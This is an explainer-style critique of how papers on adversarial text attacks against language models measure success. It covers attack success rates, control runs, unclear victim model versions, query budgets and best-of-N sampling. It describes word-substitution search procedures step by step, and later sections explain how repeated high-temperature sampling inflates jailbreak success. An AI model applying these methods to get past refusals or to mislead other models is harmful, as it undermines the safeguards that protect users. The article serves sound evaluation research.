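A problem like the hotel one takes several calculations, but the AGLS prompt rules out intermediate steps, so a model has to give the final number directly. This may partly explain why GPT-4 scores 27.50% on GSM8K in the AGLS paper and 77.10% in the G2PIA paper, but Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

Clean accuracy on Math QA is also low in the AGLS results. Six of the nine models in the main results answer fewer than 14% of the unaltered questions correctly, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. One of them, Google's Gemma-2-27B, scores 10.33% on Math QA but 70.00% on GSM8K.

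Clean accuracy also depends on how the instruction is worded. ChatGPT's 13.14% in PromptRobust is an average over clean instructions, with a standard deviation of 8.48 points, so its score varied widely even without an attack. Flan-T5-large, which has 0.8 billion parameters, averaged 14.22% with a standard deviation of 3.25 points. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why ChatGPT did no better than a far smaller model on these problems.

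Clean accuracy also depends on how a program extracts the answer from the reply. Suppose a model replies to the hotel problem, "There are 27 rooms and 40 guests, so Isabelle needs 400 ml." A program that takes the first number will record 27 and mark the reply wrong, which lowers clean accuracy. One that takes the last number will mark it right. One that accepts any matching number will also mark it right, but it inflates clean accuracy because it would accept "either 270 ml or 400 ml" too.

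An error of this kind does not change the ratio of accuracies if it is equally common before and after the attack. For example, if a program fails to recognize a fifth of correct replies, a true fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% is measured as a fall from 72% to 48%, and the ASR is 33% either way.

The ASR can be inflated when altered questions lead to longer replies. For example, the program might miss a fifth of the correct replies before the attack and two-fifths after it. A model whose true accuracy stayed at 90% would then appear to fall from 72% to 54%. The ASR would be 25%, even though the attack hadn't caused any wrong answers.

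Answer options inflate clean accuracy in a different way, and they also limit how high an ASR can go. If an attack reduces a model that gets 60% of five-option questions right to guessing at random, the model will still get about 20% right. The ratio of accuracies then gives an ASR of 67%, while the share of originally correct answers that become wrong is 80%. On questions without options, an equally disruptive attack could bring both figures close to 100%.

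### How many answers change without an attack?

A language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, because it normally picks each word partly at random. Some right answers will therefore turn wrong on a second run even if the question hasn't changed. A no-attack control measures how many by running the unchanged questions again.

The TDA and AGLS papers define ASR as the share of right answers that an attack makes wrong, so guessing can inflate it. If a model guesses on 100 of the true-or-false questions in DeepMind's dataset, it will get about 50 right. On a second run, under an attack that does nothing, about 25 of those 50 will turn wrong and about 25 of the other 50 will turn right. Accuracy stays at about 50%, so the ratio of accuracies correctly shows no effect, but ASR is about 50%.

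Clean accuracy limits this background rate, which is the share of right answers that turn wrong on a second run. If the two runs are independent, the rate can't be more than one minus clean accuracy, on average. It reaches that limit when the model is equally likely to get every question right, and it is zero when the model always gets the same questions right and the rest wrong. The rate could be anywhere from 0% to 27.70% at a clean accuracy of 72.30%, and from 0% to 78.67% at 21.33%. Finding the actual rate requires a second run.

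The control has two parts. First, the experimenters rerun the unaltered questions with the same settings and count the right answers that turn wrong. Then they make a harmless edit, a change that preserves the meaning and wasn't chosen for its effect on the model. The edit should resemble the attack in kind and size. For a synonym attack, it could replace the same number of words with ordinary synonyms. For an attack that adds a sentence, it could add a neutral one such as "The hotel has a garden."

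Suppose a model answers 216 of 300 questions correctly. On the second run, 12 of those 216 answers (6%) become wrong. With the harmless edit, 30 (14%) become wrong, and with the attack, 108 (50%) do. The attack causes 78 more errors than the harmless edit, and that difference, 36% of the originally correct answers, is a better estimate of the effect of the attack's design.

An alternative is to attack only the questions that the model answers correctly in several clean runs. This removes most lucky guesses, but it also removes questions the model answers correctly only some of the time, which may be where a real attack does the most damage. The result should therefore accompany the ordinary ASR, not replace it.

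Instruction attacks need the harmless edit for another reason. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions of each kind and attacked the three that scored best. An instruction can score best partly because its exact wording happens to suit the test questions. Almost any rewording would then lower the score a little, and PDR would include that loss in the attack's measured effect.

An experiment with G2PIA comes closest to a harmless-edit control in these papers. Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with two random versions on GPT-3.5, using GSM8K and a set of online forum questions they call Web-based QA. One version replaced the question's subject, verb and object with random synonyms, and the other inserted text at a random position.

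| Change to the question | ASR on GSM8K | ASR on Web-based QA |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 18.33% | 11.49% |
| Text at a random position | 29.18% | 14.20% |
| G2PIA | 47.60% | 42.42% |

G2PIA is clearly stronger than either random version, so its design contributes something. But random synonyms alone had an ASR of 18.33% on GSM8K, well over a third of G2PIA's. Some of that 18.33% may reflect damaged questions rather than unsteady answers, since a randomly chosen synonym can change what a question means.

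An experiment with AGLS has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues replaced the adaptive choice of words with a fixed rule that always took the middle candidate. On GSM8K, this lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 27.50% to 17.50%, an ASR of 36.36%, compared with 90.91% for the full method. The middle candidate may be a poor substitute for the original word, so the fixed rule is a weaker attack rather than a harmless edit.

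In the G2PIA comparison, the attacks that add irrelevant text give a rough idea of the background rate on the two main tests. StressTest's empty phrases have an ASR of 1.78% on SQuAD 2.0 and 8.15% on Math, and CheckList's random strings have 3.64% and 23.41%. Background changes of that size could explain very little of G2PIA's 79.50% ASR on SQuAD 2.0, but they could explain a good deal more of its 44.87% on Math if the older attacks' figures come from the same questions.

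## Were the new attack and its baselines run on the same model?

The G2PIA, TDA and AGBS papers describe their comparisons as attacks on ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-3.5-turbo. But G2PIA's figures match those for an older OpenAI model, and one of AGBS's entries matches GPT-4o. TDA's success rate on Math is 31.72% or 81.48%, depending on which GPT-3.5 model it attacks.

### What "GPT-3.5" refers to

GPT-3.5 is a family of OpenAI models. OpenAI launched its chat service, ChatGPT, in November 2022 with a model from this family. Developers choose a model by name through a programming interface. An early model, text-davinci-003, continues whatever text it receives, while OpenAI built the later gpt-3.5-turbo for conversation.

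The name gpt-3.5-turbo points to whichever snapshot OpenAI has currently assigned to it. A four-digit suffix specifies a snapshot by date, so gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 is from 6 November 2023 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 is from 25 January 2024. "ChatGPT-3.5" is an informal label that could mean any of these, so a reader has to work out from the figures which model was attacked.

### G2PIA and text-davinci-003

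Zhang and colleagues test G2PIA on seven victim models and then compare it with older attacks on ChatGPT-3.5. All six of G2PIA's figures in that comparison (clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and ASR on each of two tests) are identical to those for text-davinci-003 in the main results. The main results also include gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 as a separate model.

| Result | ASR on SQuAD 2.0 | ASR on Math |
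|---|---|---|
| G2PIA, as shown in the comparison | 79.50% | 44.87% |
| G2PIA on text-davinci-003 | 79.50% | 44.87% |
| G2PIA on gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 81.46% | 29.72% |
| Best older attack in the comparison | 78.59% (TextFooler) | 33.46% (BertAttack) |

With the gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 figures, G2PIA's lead on SQuAD 2.0 would grow from 0.91 to 2.87 points, but on Math it would fall behind BertAttack. Its printed Math ASR of 29.72% is also too high for the accuracies beside it. A fall from 21.33% to 15.99% gives an ASR of 25.04%, which would put G2PIA behind TextFooler's 26.02% as well.

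G2PIA's lead depends on the victim model. Of the seven models in the main results, only text-davinci-003 and the two smaller Llama 2 models have a Math ASR above BertAttack's 33.46%. This doesn't show that BertAttack is the stronger attack on Math, because its figure may come from yet another snapshot.

In this paper, "ChatGPT-3.5" probably means text-davinci-003. The paper says that "the first-generation ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo" have the weakest defenses, and it counts text-davinci-003 as one of the four ChatGPT models in a table. For the rows to match, the older attacks' figures would also have to come from text-davinci-003. But the paper attributes those attacks to PromptBench, where Zhu and colleagues call the model they attacked ChatGPT.

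Clean accuracy can't show which model produced a row of results. On Math, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 both answered 21.33% of the unaltered questions correctly, but their accuracies under attack were 11.76% and 15.99%. The attack success rate (ASR) on Math also differed between the two GPT-4 snapshots, at 32.00% for June 2023 and 26.49% for January 2024.

The paper uses the 44.87% once more, to compare G2PIA with MathAttack, an earlier attack that had an ASR of 41.15% against ChatGPT-3.5 on GSM8K. G2PIA's 44.87% comes from Math, so the two figures are from different datasets. On GSM8K, G2PIA reached 48.47% against text-davinci-003 and 47.60% against gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, either of which would have given it a larger lead over MathAttack.

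### TDA on two versions of GPT-3.5

The TDA paper reports its main results on gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and four other models. For the comparison with older attacks, Zhang and colleagues switched to "chatgpt 3.5", saying in a footnote that this was fairer on the data from PromptBench. The table shows how the ASR of the synonym-replacement variant changed.

| Test | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | "chatgpt 3.5" | Six older attacks |
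|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.16% | 79.05% | 0.70% to 78.08% |
| Math | 31.72% | 81.48% | 33.11% to 48.96% |
| GSM8K | 45.57% | 71.51% | 32.40% to 68.74% |

The synonym variant beats every older attack on all three tests when the victim is "chatgpt 3.5". With the figures for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, it would trail TextFooler and BertAttack on SQuAD 2.0, four older attacks on GSM8K, and all six on Math.

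The misleading-sentence variant's lead depends less on which model is used. On SQuAD 2.0, its ASR is 84.19% against gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 83.02% against "chatgpt 3.5", so it leads with either model. On Math, the printed ASR of 38.32% for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would put it behind CheckList and StressTest, but the ASR calculated from the accuracies printed beside it is 77.56%, which would put it ahead of all six.

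Using the same victim model as the baselines was right, and the switch is disclosed in a footnote. But "chatgpt 3.5" has no date, so another team can't find the same model. The synonym variant also succeeds unusually often against this model. Across the five models in the main results, the variant's highest ASR is 58.44% on SQuAD 2.0, 43.90% on Math and 45.57% on GSM8K, all far below the figures in the comparison.

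The change of model may not explain the whole difference. Clean accuracy changed too, from 96.67% to 71.16% on SQuAD 2.0 and from 89.16% to 72.30% on Math. But on GSM8K, clean accuracy is 77.82% under both labels, while attacked accuracy is 42.36% for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 22.17% for "chatgpt 3.5". Two models can tie exactly, but it is unclear whether the 77.82% was measured separately for each label.

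### AGBS and GPT-4o

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the AGBS paper, describes its comparison as an experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo. But its list of victim models doesn't include GPT-3.5. The only OpenAI models listed are GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o.

In the comparison, AGBS has a clean accuracy of 88.00%, an attacked accuracy of 33.33% and an ASR of 62.13% on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems. The same three figures appear in the main results for "gpt-4o-latest".

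TDA's entry in the same column seems to come from a different model. Its attacked accuracy of 64.87% and ASR of 20.28% match the TDA paper's results for the misleading-sentence variant against gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. The clean accuracy does not match; a later section covers figures that change between papers. If both matches are right, the column compares an attack on GPT-4o with an attack on GPT-3.5.

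The mismatch may not have helped AGBS much here. The same TDA variant had an ASR of 19.42% on SVAMP against gpt-4-1106-preview, almost the same as against GPT-3.5. That model isn't GPT-4o, but the result doesn't suggest that TDA would have come close to 62.13% against a newer OpenAI model.

The victim model matters more on Math QA. AGBS's ASR in the comparison is 60.61%, which matches neither OpenAI model in the main results (31.08% for gpt-4o-latest and 28.87% for gpt-4-turbo). The 60.61% may therefore come from GPT-3.5-turbo, as the paper states. With either of the other two figures, AGBS would have ranked below TDA and all six older attacks, and above only G2PIA.

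Other labels in the paper also make it hard to tell which model is which. The same GSM8K result, a fall from 27.50% to 2.50%, is labeled "gpt-4-turbo" in one table and "gpt-4" in another, while the text gives the model as gpt-4-0125-preview. The GSM8K score of Google's Gemma-2-9B falls from 12.50% to 7.50% in the main results, but from 50.00% to 5.00% in an experiment with the attack's settings. The appendix lists that second result under the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. An exact match between two rows is therefore good evidence that they share a source, but either row could have the wrong label.

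### Why the victim matters

Models are trained on different data and with different methods, so an edit that confuses one may not affect another. Zhu and colleagues found that their seven attacks had an average PDR on SQuAD 2.0 of 5% for Flan-T5-large and 22% for ChatGPT. They also found that larger versions of Meta's Llama 2 were usually more robust than smaller ones, and that chat-tuned versions were generally more robust than untuned ones.

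Scores can also change a great deal when a model is replaced by a new version under the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved over the same period. Two teams that attacked "GPT-4" that spring and summer could therefore have started from very different clean accuracies.

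Even with the same snapshot, the settings may differ. A chat service normally puts a system prompt, or standing instructions, before the user's message, while a developer using the API can write a different one or leave it out. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, it always picks the most likely word, and higher settings make its answers vary more between runs. Newer models often also have a setting for how much they reason before answering.

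OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024 and the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo in September 2024. A team that wants to add a new attack to an old table of results from those models can no longer run it on them through OpenAI. It has to choose a model that is still available and rerun the older attacks on it. Open models avoid this problem because anyone who has a copy of the files can keep using the same version.

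### Does an attack carry over to another model?

Comparing attacks run on different models would matter little if text written to fool one model worked about as well on another. Zhu and colleagues tested this property, called transfer. For each dataset and type of instruction, they took the altered instructions that reduced one model's performance the most and gave them to another model.

Instructions altered to mislead one model usually did much less damage to another. Those that BertAttack had altered to mislead ChatGPT lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by an average of 5% and Flan-UL2's by 8%. Instructions written against Flan-T5-large lowered ChatGPT's performance by 18%. CheckList's random strings had almost no effect on ChatGPT when transferred from any of the other three models tested. Most of the standard deviations were larger than the averages, so an instruction that hurt one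 model's performance might not affect another's, or might even improve it.

The GPT-4 results in PromptRobust are transfer results, because Zhu and colleagues optimized the instructions against ChatGPT. On Math, the average drop was 33% for ChatGPT and 2% for GPT-4, which fits their caution that the instructions might transfer badly. On SQuAD 2.0, though, the drop was slightly larger for GPT-4 (27%) than for ChatGPT (22%). Neither GPT-4 figure measures what an attack designed for GPT-4 would have achieved.

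Some baselines are also harder to update for a new model than others. G2PIA generates its text without querying the victim model, so testing a new model only requires sending it the same altered questions and counting the errors. BertAttack and TextFooler choose their words by testing them on the victim. Reusing their old text on a new model measures only how well the attack transfers, so a comparison at full strength requires a new search.

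### How newer models respond

None of the three papers covers models as recent as GPT-5, but *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) does. It tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, along with three Llama and three Qwen3 models. It used six multiple-choice tests, including MathQA, and made 15 kinds of edits that should leave the right answer unchanged. Some edits add typos or extra spaces, or delete common words such as "of". Others put quotation marks or blank lines around the text, assign the model a persona, or reword the question using GPT-4o.

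These edits are more like the harmless-edit control from the previous section than like TextFooler or AGBS, because no program searched for the most damaging versions. They can show how sensitive newer models are to wording, but not how well those models would withstand the attacks in the earlier tables.

The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the six tests, in percentage points. A negative number means accuracy rose. The two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered without seeing any solved examples.

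| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 9.32 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 9.42 |
| Quotation marks around the text | 1.87 | 0.77 | 4.64 | 21.61 |
| Persona | 0.96 | 4.01 | 0.35 | 14.78 |
| Words replaced by paraphrase | 0.08 | 4.83 | 0.45 | −2.73 |

The most damaging edit in the table depends on the model. For Claude it is extra spaces, for GPT-5 and Qwen it is typos, and for Llama it is quotation marks. If one team had tested typos on GPT-5 and another had tested quotation marks on Llama, a table of their results would have made quotation marks look more than twice as damaging as typos, although on GPT-5 typos did about twelve times as much damage as quotation marks.

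The difference between models may come partly from how Romanou and colleagues collected the answers. They asked Claude and GPT-5 to output only a letter, with Claude's temperature set to zero and GPT-5's reasoning set to its minimum. For the open models, they compared the probabilities each model gave the answer options. GPT-5 might have done better with a higher reasoning setting.

The edits had a larger effect on GSM8K, where a model has to produce its own answer. Adding quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the text lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.05% to an average of 20.47%, but Llama 3.3-70B's only from 53.75% to 49.23%. As ASRs, these drops are 69% for Qwen and 8% for Llama. The gap of about 60 points is larger than the difference between TDA's two Math results.

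*Brittlebench* also measures whether edits change which model looks best. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each test before and after each edit, and the order changed in 63% of cases. They measured the size of the change with rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0.94 when two neighbors in a list of six swap places. Without solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for blank lines.

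A change in the models' ranking doesn't always mean a large effect. Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B were less than two points apart on the unaltered questions, so a few different answers could reverse their order. But the correlations for quotation marks and blank lines are low enough that these alterations typically changed the ranking by more than a single swap between neighboring models.

For MathQA, *Brittlebench* shows the accuracies only in a chart, but it does compare the effect of wording with the effect of difficulty. The method records whether a model gets each question right under each wording, then splits the variance of these results into two parts:

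total variance = variance between questions + average variance between wordings of the same question

Suppose a test has two questions, and a model answers one correctly under every wording and the other under half of the wordings. Its average scores on the two questions are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variance between wordings is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for two-thirds of the total variance of 0.1875.

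On MathQA, most of the variance came from differences in difficulty between questions. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on two of the other tests, MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). MathQA may therefore be one of the steadier tests for comparing models, at least for ordinary edits like these.

Letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning made it only slightly more robust to typos, deleted common words and extra spaces. Romanou and colleagues found that, across all six tests, its accuracy fell by an average of 2.79 points without written reasoning and 2.38 points with it. On MathQA, written reasoning improved accuracy only a little. They suggest this may be because Claude was already close to the highest score it could reach.

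## Did each attack get the same number of tries and the same resources?

The attacks in these tables had very different resources, and the papers report them in ways that can't be compared directly. In the G2PIA comparison, Zhang and colleagues label each attack "Free", "Dependent" or "Both" in a column headed "Query". In the TDA comparison, Zhang and colleagues give an average time in seconds. The AGLS comparison includes neither measure, and none of the three tables gives the number of calls to the victim model.

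### What an attack spends

Calls to the victim model are the most obvious resource an attack uses, since a commercial provider charges for each one and may notice an unusual number of them. An attack can also call a helper model, or rank candidates with a small model such as BERT on the attacker's own computer. Ranking them locally takes computing time but no calls to the victim.

Two attacks that make the same number of calls can still cost different amounts, because providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Every call about a SQuAD 2.0 question has to include the paragraph the question is about. With a 120-word paragraph and a 10-word question, 100 calls send 13,000 words, while 100 calls with a 15-word equation send 1,500. A victim model that writes out its reasoning before answering also adds tokens to each reply.

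Some models return a probability for each possible answer, and others return only text. An attacker learns more from a hundred calls with probabilities than from a hundred without. Suppose that replacing one word lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to 60%. An attacker who sees the probabilities will keep the new word and build on it, but one who sees only the text gets the same right answer both times and can't tell that the change helped.

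### How a word search uses its calls

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, describe the kind of search that TextFooler and similar attacks use. Trying every combination of replacements is impractical because a text with W words and T possible replacements for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. The hotel problem has 56 words, so ten replacements for each word would give about 2 × 10^58 versions.

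The attack takes a shortcut by working out which words matter most:

1. It sends the original text and records the probability of the right answer (1 call).
2. It deletes each word in turn and records how far that probability falls (56 calls).
3. It takes the word whose deletion did the most damage, tries its ten replacements and keeps the worst one for the victim (10 calls).
4. It moves to the next word on the list and repeats step 3 until the victim answers wrongly or no words are left.

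The attack uses 1 + 56 + 30 = 87 calls if the third replacement succeeds, and 1 + 56 + 560 = 617 if none does. Real attacks use fewer calls because they skip words like "the" and don't send the victim model replacements that fail a similarity test.

A plain greedy search skips the ranking and tries every replacement at every position, keeps the best change, then repeats the process. Three changes to the hotel problem would take 560 + 550 + 540 = 1,650 calls. Beam search keeps several of the best versions at each stage. With eight versions, the same three changes would take 560 + 4,400 + 4,320 = 9,280 calls. All three searches can produce the same kind of altered text, so a reader can't tell from an example how many calls the attack used.

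An average number of calls can also be misleading, because failed attacks usually use the most calls. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 questions after 100 calls each and fails on the other 40 after 600 calls each. The average is 100 calls over the successes and 300 over all the questions. Dividing all 30,000 calls by the 60 successes gives 500 calls per success.

### One instruction for many questions

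Zhu and colleagues report an average of about 100 passes through the dataset for each altered instruction. That is about 20,000 model calls with their 200 SQuAD 2.0 questions and 16,000 with their 160 math problems. They altered 12 instructions with each of seven attacks, making 84 altered instructions per dataset. At the average rate, SQuAD 2.0 would take about 1.68 million calls to each model.

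The number of calls per question in an instruction attack depends on how many questions share the instruction. The table compares an instruction attack with a hypothetical question attack that makes 100 calls for each question.

| Questions attacked | Instruction attack | Question attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 calls | 100 calls |
| 200 | 20,000 calls (100 each) | 20,000 calls (100 each) |
| 10,000 | 20,000 calls (2 each) | 1,000,000 calls (100 each) |

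These totals leave out the last call, in which the victim answers the finished input. On the 200 sampled questions, the two attacks use the same number of calls. To mislead a model on just one question, the instruction attack needs 200 times as many calls as the other attack, along with the other 199 questions and their answers. It needs only one-fiftieth as many calls to spoil a whole service, as the last row shows. That reduction assumes the instruction does as much damage to new questions as to the 200 used to build it, which a team would have to test.

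The average of 100 passes also covers attacks that need very different amounts of searching. StressTest has only three versions of its empty phrase, while Zhu and colleagues generated 50 random strings for CheckList. Adding one random string requires no calls to the victim model, but trying all 50 on the SQuAD 2.0 sample and keeping the most damaging one would take 10,000 calls. Both attacks have the label "Free" in the G2PIA comparison, which is accurate only if nobody used the victim's replies to pick the phrase or the string.

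### What "query-free" leaves out

Zhang and colleagues describe G2PIA as a query-free attack that needs little computation. But that description leaves out calls to the helper model, GPT-4 Turbo, which retries until it writes a sentence whose similarity to the question is within 0.05 of the 0.5 target. They don't give the average number of attempts. If one sentence in five passed, the attack would need about five helper calls per question, or about 1,500 for the sample of 300.

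G2PIA's helper model, gpt-4-0125-preview, is also one of the seven victims. When G2PIA attacks that victim, it calls the model under attack, but uses those calls to write sentences, not to test them. The misleading-sentence variant of TDA has the same overlap with gpt-4-1106-preview.

Choosing an attack's settings can also require calls to the victim model. Zhang and colleagues tested nine values for each of two G2PIA settings against ChatGPT-3.5 on GSM8K. If each test used the usual 300 questions, that took 18 × 300 = 5,400 calls. The best target similarity was 0.5, the paper's default. If these tests guided that choice, the attack on ChatGPT-3.5 benefited from thousands of calls that the "Free" label doesn't cover.

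TDA's synonym variant does almost all of its work offline. With ten synonyms for each of the three words it replaces, it would use BERT to compare 1,000 candidates with the target. Calculating the targets takes up to 1,000 rounds, each with up to 1,000 steps per question, or at most 300 million steps for 300 questions. Each step is simple arithmetic that an ordinary computer does quickly, and none involves the victim model, so neither the number of candidates nor the number of steps is comparable with the number of queries.

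In the AGLS paper, Zhang and colleagues start from BERT's 13,000 most likely words for each blank and narrow them to 100. BERT scores its whole vocabulary in one pass, so 13,000, the largest number in the paper, is also not a count of calls to the victim model.

The number of calls AGLS makes is harder to determine. In the step-by-step description, it uses only BERT's similarity score, so it doesn't call the victim until the text is finished. But the formula for the attack's goal includes the victim's output at the end of every clause. Zhang and colleagues give the complexity as O(n × k), which grows in proportion to the number of clauses times the number of candidates. Splitting the hotel problem at its punctuation gives eight clauses, so with 100 candidates the product is 800, which could be 800 comparisons by BERT or 800 calls to GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues write that AGLS has a "balanced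 query count", but they don't give the number.

| Attack | Calls to the victim to build the text | Other models used | Cost as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust's seven attacks | about 100 passes per instruction on average | depends on the attack | average number of passes |
| G2PIA | none | GPT-4 Turbo, BERT, word2vec | "Free" |
| TDA, synonyms | none | BERT | 1.75 seconds |
| TDA, misleading sentences | none | GPT-4 Turbo, BERT | 1.73 seconds |
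| AGLS | not stated | BERT | about 2 seconds |

The older attacks have some advantages in resources too. TextFooler and BertAttack get feedback from the victim model, and G2PIA doesn't. If G2PIA's narrow lead on SQuAD 2.0 survived the other problems with that comparison, the lack of feedback would make the lead more impressive. But G2PIA also uses GPT-4 Turbo, which is far better at generating text than the synonym lists and small models behind the older attacks. An attacker with little access to the victim but plenty of money for a helper model might prefer G2PIA, while one with plenty of access but little money might prefer TextFooler.

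### Why seconds don't settle it

The running times in the TDA comparison are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues list StressTest as the slowest attack, at 2.84 seconds, although it only adds a stock phrase. TextFooler takes 2.80 seconds and BertAttack 1.04.

If BertAttack made 100 calls per question, one after another, 1.04 seconds would allow about 10 milliseconds per call, which is too fast for a chat model answering over the internet. The figure may exclude the time the victim model took to reply, the calls may have run in parallel, or the attack may have made far fewer than 100 calls. Zhang and colleagues don't define the measure, so we can't tell from the column which attack searched more.

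In the AGLS paper, Zhang and colleagues define attack time as the average time to generate an attack text. On GSM8K, it ranges from 0.85 seconds when the victim is Gemma-2-27B to 2.49 seconds when it is Qwen2.5-14B. If the program relied only on BERT, the victim should make little difference, apart from the particular questions in each sample. Against GPT-4, the average is 2.31 seconds, which is enough time for a few calls in a row but not for 800.

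Running time also depends on the computer, the network and how busy the provider is. A team with better hardware could halve it without changing the attack.

### How repeated tries raise the success rate

Giving an attack more tries raises its success rate even if no single try gets any better. Suppose each try has a probability p of making the victim answer a certain question wrongly, and the tries are independent. The probability that one try fails is 1 − p, and the probability that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

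1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.10 on every question, one try succeeds on 10% of questions and ten tries succeed on 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

An attack's single-try success rate isn't enough to predict its success rate over ten tries. An attack might have a 20% chance per try on half of the questions and no chance on the rest. Its single-try rate is 10%, but ten independent tries would succeed on about 45% of the questions (half of 1 − 0.8^10), compared with 65% if every question had a 10% chance per try.

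| Tries per question | p = 0.10 on every question | p = 0.20 on half, 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The second attack never gets past 50% because extra tries don't help on questions it can't break. For a given single-try success rate, repeated tries help most when every question is equally vulnerable.

The number of tries can reverse a ranking. If the second attack had p = 0.30 on half of the questions, it would succeed more often than the first with one try (15% vs. 10%) but less often with ten (49% vs. 65%). Both results are correct, but a paper that reported only one would suggest that one attack was better regardless of the number of tries.

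The formula assumes the tries are independent. If a model always gives the same reply to the same text, sending that text ten times is no better than sending it once. Different rewordings of a question may also all fail because they leave the easy part of the question intact. In both cases, ten tries raise the chance of success less than the formula predicts.

An attack may use fewer tries than its limit allows. If each try has a 10% chance of success and the attacker stops at the first success or after ten tries, the average is about 6.5 tries per question. When a paper reports only this average, readers can't tell how many tries the attack was allowed on the hardest questions.

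Repeated tries also make it more likely that a model's ordinary errors are counted as successful attacks. If a model gets a question wrong 5% of the time, asking it ten times gives a 40% chance of at least one wrong answer. If one wrong answer counts as a success, an "attack" that changes nothing would have a 40% success rate on such questions.

None of the newer attacks seems to benefit from this way of counting. G2PIA, TDA and AGLS define their attacks with one finished attack text per question, and the victim's reply to it is right or wrong. The instruction attacks in PromptRobust test about 100 versions, but they keep the one that does the most damage overall and score every question with it. If Zhu and colleagues had counted a question as broken whenever any version broke it, their rates would have been higher. A search that stops separately for each question, like the word search above,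 does benefit.

### One reply against the best of 49

Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tries in experiments on jailbreaks, where success means that a model complies with a request it should refuse. The same arithmetic applies when success means that a model gets a math problem wrong.

In a 2023 study, Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own method and 31% for an older one. Their method collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 combinations of settings for how the model picks its words, while the older method collected one. A scoring program chose the most promising of the 392 replies, and a second program decided whether it counted as a success. With 392 independent tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

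Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the number of tries. They collected 49 replies to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. The single-try success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 success rate was higher and rose with temperature.

Temperature had this effect because it changed how the chances of success were spread across requests. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. The average chance per try stayed about the same, but the small chances added up over 49 tries. The two attacks in the table above differ in the same way.

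The success rate also depends on who picks the best reply. If the judge looks at all 49, one success is enough. If a separate scoring program picks one first, it may pick a failure even when another reply succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the program lowered the rate only modestly. With a random choice, the rate would fall to the single-try average. In a question-answering test, a researcher with the answer key can always find a successful reply if there is one, but an attacker who doesn't know the right answer can't, so the two would report different rates from the same replies.

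In another experiment, they sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one successful reply. In the earlier study that supplied the requests, the success rate was 31% with a single reply and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. Most of the rise from 31% to 88% could therefore come from asking repeatedly, although the judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% doesn't precisely measure what that method adds.

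### Success at every budget

Plotting the success rate against the number of calls allowed avoids the need to choose a single budget. Yoo and colleagues did this in 2020 for several search methods, with the same permitted changes for each. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, trained to classify reviews or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both models return probabilities, which gave the search more information than it would get from a chat model that returns only text.

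They held the permitted changes fixed because earlier papers often introduced a new search method together with new rules for replacing words, which made it impossible to tell which had raised the success rate. One of their examples is the original TextFooler paper, which compared its attack with an older one that filtered replacements differently.

The table shows some of their results for BERT on Yelp reviews. These attacks had no limit on calls and took replacements from WordNet, a database of related words. The number of calls is the average per successfully attacked review.

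| Search method | ASR | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words in random order | 53.9% | 118 |
| Rank words by deletion, then replace | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Beam search, keeping eight versions | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The genetic algorithm and particle swarm each keep a group of 60 altered texts and repeatedly change and combine them. Particle swarm has the highest success rate, about 21 points above ranking by deletion, but it uses more than 120 times as many calls. The genetic algorithm does slightly worse than the greedy search and uses more than five times as many calls.

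The source of the replacement words affected the success rate even more than the search method did. On the same reviews, ranking by deletion succeeded 33.7% of the time with one source and 91.9% with another. Within any one source, the best and worst search methods differed by at most 24 percentage points.

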